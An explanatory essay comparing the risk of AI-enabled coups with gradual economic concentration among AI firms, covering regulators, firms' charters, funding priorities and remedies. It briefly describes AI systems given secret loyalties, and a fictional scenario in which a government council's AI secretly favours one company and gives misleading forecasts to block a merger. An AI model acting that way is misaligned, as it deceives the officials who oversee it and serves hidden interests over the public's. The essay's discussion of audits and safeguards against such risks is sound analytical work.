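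AI does have one advantage of scale that social networks lacked. If a developer's internal models speed up its research enough, as in an intelligence explosion, the developer pulls away from its rivals and could end up with a monopoly. The same lead would give it the exclusive access that Davidson worries about, so the risks of gradual concentration and a coup share this cause.

**Vertical integration**, where one company operates at several layers, gives large firms another advantage. It can be good for customers, since a company that makes both chips and models doesn't have to pay another firm's profit margin on the chips. But a company that supplies its rivals can also cut them off or favour its own products. Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. That danger has eased,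 since OpenAI now gets computing power from several companies.

Other ties between firms have replaced that one. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues collected over 13,000 public documents and recorded who supplies, funds or works with whom. For example, Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that had been preparing training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

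The best-connected tenth of companies in this network hold 80% of the ties. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The top tenth's share has risen, but so has the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is a sign of less concentration. The measures also count relationships rather than money, and their search began with 36 large model providers, so it was bound to find a lot about them.

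Customers may also find it hard to leave. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second service, and businesses build their software around one provider's system. The OECD expects security worries to make leaving harder still, because a company that lets AI agents into its computers may prefer to buy the agents and the protection from the same large supplier.

### What have critics and regulators done?

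The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was among the first to look beyond the models. In a 2023 report for the institute, Vipra and Myers West described the supply of computing power as profoundly monopolised at key points. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) treats talk of artificial general intelligence largely as a story that helps companies win subsidies and lenient rules. It therefore rejects the premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment, but still concludes that the firms have too much power. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the Mozilla Foundation made a narrower case in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024). They argued that the companies which already dominate cloud computing, data and app distribution would use that dominance to capture AI, and that competition authorities should act before the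 market settles.

The ICLE, a law and economics centre, argues that regulators should look at AI's particular features rather than copy their approach to the big technology platforms. The social-network comparison above illustrates why. But the bottlenecks in computing power remain, and the evidence for concentration is strongest there.

The American, British and European authorities jointly warned in July 2024 about control of key inputs and about partnerships between large firms and AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry that January into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to revenue, some say in the developers' decisions and access to sensitive information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners'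 computing services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for these developers to switch cloud providers and could leave other developers short of computing power, but they did not find that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships and decided that its merger powers did not apply to any of them. It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but not that it had taken control. The CMA has gone further against Google's search engine, an established product. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose special rules. The designation covers the AI answers in Google's results. The next month, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under its strictest rules for digital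 companies.

Regulators have so far been more successful at describing the new arrangements between AI firms than at changing them. Merger law was written for companies that buy each other, but AI firms have found other ways to combine. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call this an acquisition by proxy.

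### Is the wealth turning into political power?

Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales to explain how market power becomes political power. A firm with market power has extra profits to spend on politics and a strong reason to spend them, because favorable rules protect those profits. The OECD likewise warns that dominant AI firms could shape regulation through lobbying. Neither source shows how far this has gone in AI.

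AI firms and their backers have plenty of money to spend on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates on the other side of that argument. AI firms limit each other's political influence as long as they spend against each other, though voters might reasonably dislike a contest in which AI companies pay for both sides. The industry has also lost when it was fairly united. Many AI firms and investors wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025.

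Outside elections, governments and courts still give these companies orders and expect them to obey. A Munich court found OpenAI liable for copyright infringement, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines it had installed there. Export controls matter more, and Nvidia's acceptance of them shows that it has not escaped the state's control. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell in China, one of its largest potential markets, and Epoch AI attributes a pause in Nvidia's official exports there to tighter US rules.

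Government dependence on AI firms could change this more than the firms' donations do. In the network that Cen and colleagues mapped, American federal agencies and the armed forces are among the organisations furthest downstream, meaning they mostly receive AI services and supply little in return. A ministry that can't function without a contractor will hesitate to punish it. Stead and Hobbs had this route from wealth to control in mind, but a list of contracts doesn't show how hard it would be for an agency to change supplier.

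The US government initially prevailed in the clearest test so far of power between a state and an AI firm. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on the military use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot about the concentration of power.

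In this case, a government tried to make an AI supplier rewrite its terms of service by threatening its business. That is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI firms already dictate terms to governments, but worrying for anyone who fears a coup. Davidson and colleagues had counted suppliers' terms of service among the safeguards that a government could not rewrite by itself. A state that can discipline an AI company can also discipline it for refusing to help with something dangerous.

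### What have the firms promised?

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, discusses both risks. He ranks AI companies among the actors who might seize power, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" to say in his job. Separately, he worries about fortunes so large that their owners can in effect set policy, and about democracy once the economy no longer needs most people's work. He supports taxing the gains, transparency laws and public scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves. He is unusually frank for someone with so much to lose, but nobody, including Anthropic's own board, could enforce the essay.

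OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The phrase could cover both a coup and economic dominance, but it is so vague that OpenAI could grow very large without clearly breaking it. Another clause might add to concentration. OpenAI promised that if a careful, well-intentioned rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. That could make AI safer by ending a race, but it would leave one fewer developer. Customers and citizens have no obvious way to enforce the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI and could perhaps act if the company abandoned its charitable mission, but that mission is much less specific than a rule about concentrating power.

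Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, is the most detailed of the three on coups. The January 2026 version forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize "illegitimate" and extreme control over society. The reasoning is close to Davidson's, in that Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some human accomplices might have.

The ban covers economic control, but under the constitution, legitimacy depends partly on how someone gained power and whether others can still hold them to account. A company that gets rich by selling better products passes the first test at every step. It would fail the second only once courts and voters could no longer restrain it, and by then a model's refusal to help might come too late to matter. So the constitution protects much more against a coup than against gradual economic concentration.

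Even the constitution's protection against coups depends on Anthropic, which writes the document, trains the model to follow it and can change either. Outsiders can test the public models, but the constitution applies to Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company acknowledges that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Tests of the public models therefore can't replace the independent audits that Davidson and colleagues proposed, because someone plotting a coup from inside a company would have little need to use a public model.

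## Which risk should get priority?

A funder with a limited budget has to consider how much good more money would do and how soon it is needed, as well as which outcome would be worse. Spending the next million dollars on a very dangerous risk can be a poor choice if plenty of people already work on it, or if nothing they do makes much difference. A funder can also reasonably leave a risk for later if there will be time to deal with it. The main dispute is whether gradual concentration allows that time.

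### How likely is each, and how bad?

Davidson has reluctantly estimated the chance of a coup. In April 2025 he told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that any percentage would be made up, and said only that he couldn't confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States below 1%. That August, in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he offered 10% and called it "very made up". He supposed that a coup requires a leader willing to do something outrageous and a plan that works technically, both of which are doubtful. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of a coup is 16%, which he treated as in the same rough range as 10%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because heads of state and company executives each have their own route to a coup.

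He gives no figure for gradual economic concentration. Its early steps seem more likely than a coup, since a few firms already control the main bottlenecks. The later steps, in which taxes, courts and voters can no longer check the power of wealth, are much harder to estimate.

Davidson is firmer about severity, writing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that coups would concentrate power more extremely. Gradual concentration would leave power with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, who could still disagree with one another, while a coup could leave one person in charge. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 article *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar adds that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. As an example of what unchecked rulers can do, she cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She considers reasons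 for optimism, such as that a ruler with nothing to fear has less reason to torture dissidents, but doesn't find them very convincing.

A coup takes over only one country, though. Davidson thinks a group that seized the United States could go on to take over the rest of the world. He cites an estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman that the British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, which means its output grew by a factor of about 8.6 relative to the rest of the world's. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so the same relative growth would raise its share to about 74%.

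That could happen without a coup. Davidson replies that a democratic United States would share more of the gains, because many of its political factions value trade and allies, and its companies would undercut one another when selling AI abroad. A dictator could make them all charge the highest possible price, but a single AI company with no competitors could also charge that much. The argument shows that a coup is worse than an economy with several large AI firms, but it gives much less reason to think a coup is worse than a monopoly.

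The two outcomes could be equally hard to reverse. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, foreign powers intervened or citizens rebelled. Hadshar expects AI to weaken these limits, since an AI-run government could keep following a dead leader's wishes, and strikes achieve little when machines do the work. The same would apply to a company that gained this much power by selling good products. But a company's gradual growth, unlike a coup, would give a government years in which it could tax the firm or split it up.

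### Can gradual concentration wait?

Davidson argues that people may not see a coup coming until it is too late to stop, and that the plotters will fight back. Someone could insert a secret loyalty into an AI years before any army used it. Gradual disempowerment gives people time to understand what is going wrong and better AI to help them fix it, so he suggests postponing work on it. He adds that people would have a very strong reason to prevent an outcome in which everyone lost everything.

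That last point doesn't apply to gradual economic concentration, because the owners of the leading firms would gain from it and have plenty of money to defend it.

Waiting also assumes that people will still be able to respond later. Hadshar questioned this in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. She imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups in each party choose the candidates using biased AI from big technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the winner is whoever promises the best state handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Wars, unemployment and arguments about whether AI is conscious may distract everyone from these changes.

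The hypothetical firm that outgrew the world raises a similar problem, because the evidence of danger could become clear only after the best time to act. In year 10, a government could still break up the firm, but the case for acting would look weak because everyone else would be richer than when the firm started.

People may foresee gradual disempowerment and still fail to stop it. Around Forethought's launch in 2025, a member of its team wrote in an online discussion that they were less convinced than some colleagues that working on the problem was valuable. They thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and prevent them, that the likelier scenarios seemed "alien" rather than terrible, and that any bad ones would be hard to avert. Someone replied that foresight isn't enough in a social dilemma, where each party does better by carrying on even though all would be better off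 if everyone stopped.

Davidson expects the few people in charge to cooperate, partly because they will deal with each other repeatedly. But when he tried to argue the other side, he found a serious obstacle. Before two countries could rely on each other's promises, each would want its own AI to inspect how the other had trained its systems. Neither would allow this, for fear that the other's AI would leak its secrets, so they would first need a way to verify the inspecting AIs.

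Davidson has also made a good case against waiting. He told 80,000 Hours that people who see a power grab coming may still lose the political fight, and that they should use the bargaining power they have now to stop automation from concentrating wealth and influence. Not all work on gradual concentration is urgent. Economists can probably leave the details of a tax system for a world without wages until they know more about that world. Rules on mergers and ownership are more urgent because they become harder to impose as the firms grow.

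### How wealth and coups reinforce each other

Davidson describes one way wealth could lead to a coup. An AI company expands openly into materials, construction, energy and robotics, and most people welcome the economic growth. If the army is slow to adopt new technology, the company may eventually have enough industrial capacity to switch to making weapons and overpower the state within months. The threat alone might be enough. Davidson guesses that as few as 10,000 drones could seize the key sites and intimidate the key people. Until those last months, an observer would see only gradual economic concentration.

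Wealth could also help a politician seize power. AI could write a personal appeal to every member of Congress, and an AI company could back each appeal with campaign money and jobs in the member's district. Davidson thinks political legitimacy, money and AI labour are each more useful to someone who has the others. He agreed with his interviewer that an alliance between a political movement and a leading AI company would be especially dangerous.

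80,000 Hours says that wealth makes it easier to prepare a power grab, and that control of a government makes it easier to get rich and to control what people know. In the article's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the country's AI computing power, but the council's AI systems, which secretly favour Apex, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize the council but don't need to, so no coup happens.

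When Qureshi suggested in an interview that a deliberate adversary was more worrying, Hadshar said she was confused about the distinction but agreed, "if I had to pick right now". She also thought that powerful people probably would try to concentrate power. The interview's summary describes gradual routes as potentially "just as dangerous" as deliberate power grabs, and Hadshar spends much of the conversation on economic change and on people losing the ability to understand events. Her emphasis on gradual routes is compatible with thinking that the worst cases involve someone exploiting them.

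### What would a funder have to believe?

Many people in governments, courts and universities work on ordinary monopolies and abuses of power, but according to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people work on the risk that AI will concentrate power to an extreme degree. Both risks are therefore neglected in their extreme forms.

One way to set priorities is to multiply a risk's probability by its harm and by the share of the risk that work now would remove. The numbers here are invented, and a coup counts as one unit of harm:

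| | Probability | Harm | Share removed by work now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Gradual concentration, if early work achieves little | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Gradual concentration, if early work achieves more | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Gradual concentration is the larger danger in every version of this example, because its probability times its harm is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for coups. Coups still get priority if early work on concentration removes only 2% of its risk. The two tie if that work removes 5%, and concentration gets priority at 6%. With Davidson's 10% as the probability of a coup, the work would have to remove 10% of the risk from concentration for the two to tie. Someone could therefore think gradual concentration is more dangerous and still be right to work on coups.

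The formula also treats the risks as separate. Suppose the work that removes 2% of the risk of gradual concentration also removes 6% of the risk of a coup, because it leaves fewer people rich enough to attempt one. That would add 0.05 × 1 × 0.06 = 0.003 to the work's score, and the two kinds of work would tie at 0.005.

Longtermists, who care greatly about effects on distant generations, have particular reason to worry about coups if they expect a dictator's rule to last longest. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, leaned towards coup risks. Its twelve priority areas included secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and oversight of AI in government. Another area, political economy, covered the intelligence curse, taxation and redistribution. Longview wanted proposals to focus on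 extreme concentration rather than existing inequalities or general technology policy, and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year. It listed the areas in no particular order, so they are only a rough guide to where the money will go.

The Future of Life Institute focused more on companies in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a grant programme it opened in 2024 with up to $4 million. The 13 funded projects include journalism about AI companies' lobbying and political influence, guidance on how national security should affect antitrust cases, and a system for AI companies to pay data owners. Other grants supported work on surveillance law, lock-in forecasts, and safeguards that users can't easily remove from open-weight models.

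### Why some people reject the comparison

Some researchers would put neither risk first. 80,000 Hours ranks highest the danger that AI systems will seize power for goals their developers never intended. Davidson told AXRP that he also considered this the most important risk, with coups second, although he put the probability of each at about 10%. He thought extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were doing it. A member of a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, went further and commented that power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as an AI takeover.

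Others see little point in separating human takeovers from AI takeovers. *New 80k problem profile*, an online post about the article, reports two of their reasons: most attempts would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, and most of the future's value would be lost whoever won. These reasons might justify treating the two as one problem, but they don't help anyone choose between auditing an AI system and breaking up its developer.

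Another group expects AI's effects to be manageable. AI may be only modestly persuasive, automated research may not lead to runaway progress, and voters, journalists and rival companies will defend the power they have. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind seen before in history. On this view, AI-enabled coups are far-fetched, and ordinary antitrust law should deal with the power of AI firms. Progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect AI to stop improving soon, but it doesn't show whether institutions can adapt.

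### Which remedies help with both?

| Remedy | Effect on gradual economic concentration | Effect on the risk of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up AI firms | Reduces it, especially early on | Lower from executives, possibly higher from heads of state |
| Wider access to models | Reduces it a little | Lower |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Almost none | Lower |
| Government oversight | Can reduce it | Lower from executives, possibly higher from heads of state |
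| A single state-led project | Ends the race between firms but creates a monopoly | Probably higher |
| Spreading capital ownership | Reduces it | Small |

**Audits** are the safeguard most specific to coups. Davidson suggests that developers deposit a copy of each model with a trusted body, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, so that nobody could destroy the evidence before better tests were available. Two developers could also audit each other's systems, or one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. None of this would restrain a company that was getting enormously rich from an honest AI. Longview Philanthropy also warns that a state could misuse such checks to control how companies train their models.

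**Breaking up firms** helps with both risks because developers can check one another only if there are at least two of them. But Davidson expects that even today's companies might be too weak to refuse a government that demanded AI without safeguards, and smaller ones would probably be weaker. More competition could also push developers to neglect safety. And a break-up wouldn't spread the wealth by itself, since the shareholders of one company usually become the shareholders of its successors.

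**Spreading capital ownership** deals with that last problem directly. In Davidson's sketch, the government taxes AI and gives everyone money that they must by law invest, spending only the returns. People would have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget. This would do little to stop a coup, since a ruler with a loyal army could confiscate the shares, but it might leave fewer private fortunes large enough to pay for a coup.

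**Wider access** to powerful models would help courts, legislators and journalists notice both a conspiracy and a slow loss of influence. Hadshar leans towards such measures, including public tools for fact-checking and forecasting, because they would help whichever route proved more dangerous. But a model's owner can still get rich from it when many people have access. The Future of Life Institute points out that today's technology giants became powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Releasing the most capable models to everyone could also help terrorists make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests sharing dangerous capabilities only with trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

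**Government oversight** most directly trades one danger for another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer supervision of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Much depends on whom the supervisors answer to, because they add to the president's power if they all report to the president, while supervisors who answer to the legislature or the courts could watch the president as well.

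Efforts to reduce the two risks conflict most over whether to have a single state-led AI project. The Forethought team member who doubted the value of work on gradual disempowerment thought that anyone who took that risk seriously had more reason to want one project, perhaps run by several countries, because it would end the race that pushes people aside. But whoever controlled that project would control all the most powerful AI, which could make a coup easier. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed single project could still be safer than the present lack of constraints on companies, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer than one.

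Hadshar and her Forethought colleague Will MacAskill prefer an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. An international body would set the terms and contract with several competing developers. This looks like the best compromise between the two risks, because governments could slow the race without putting all the AI in one place. Rival states would have to agree on who runs the body, and the leading companies would have to accept its terms while governments still have the power to insist.
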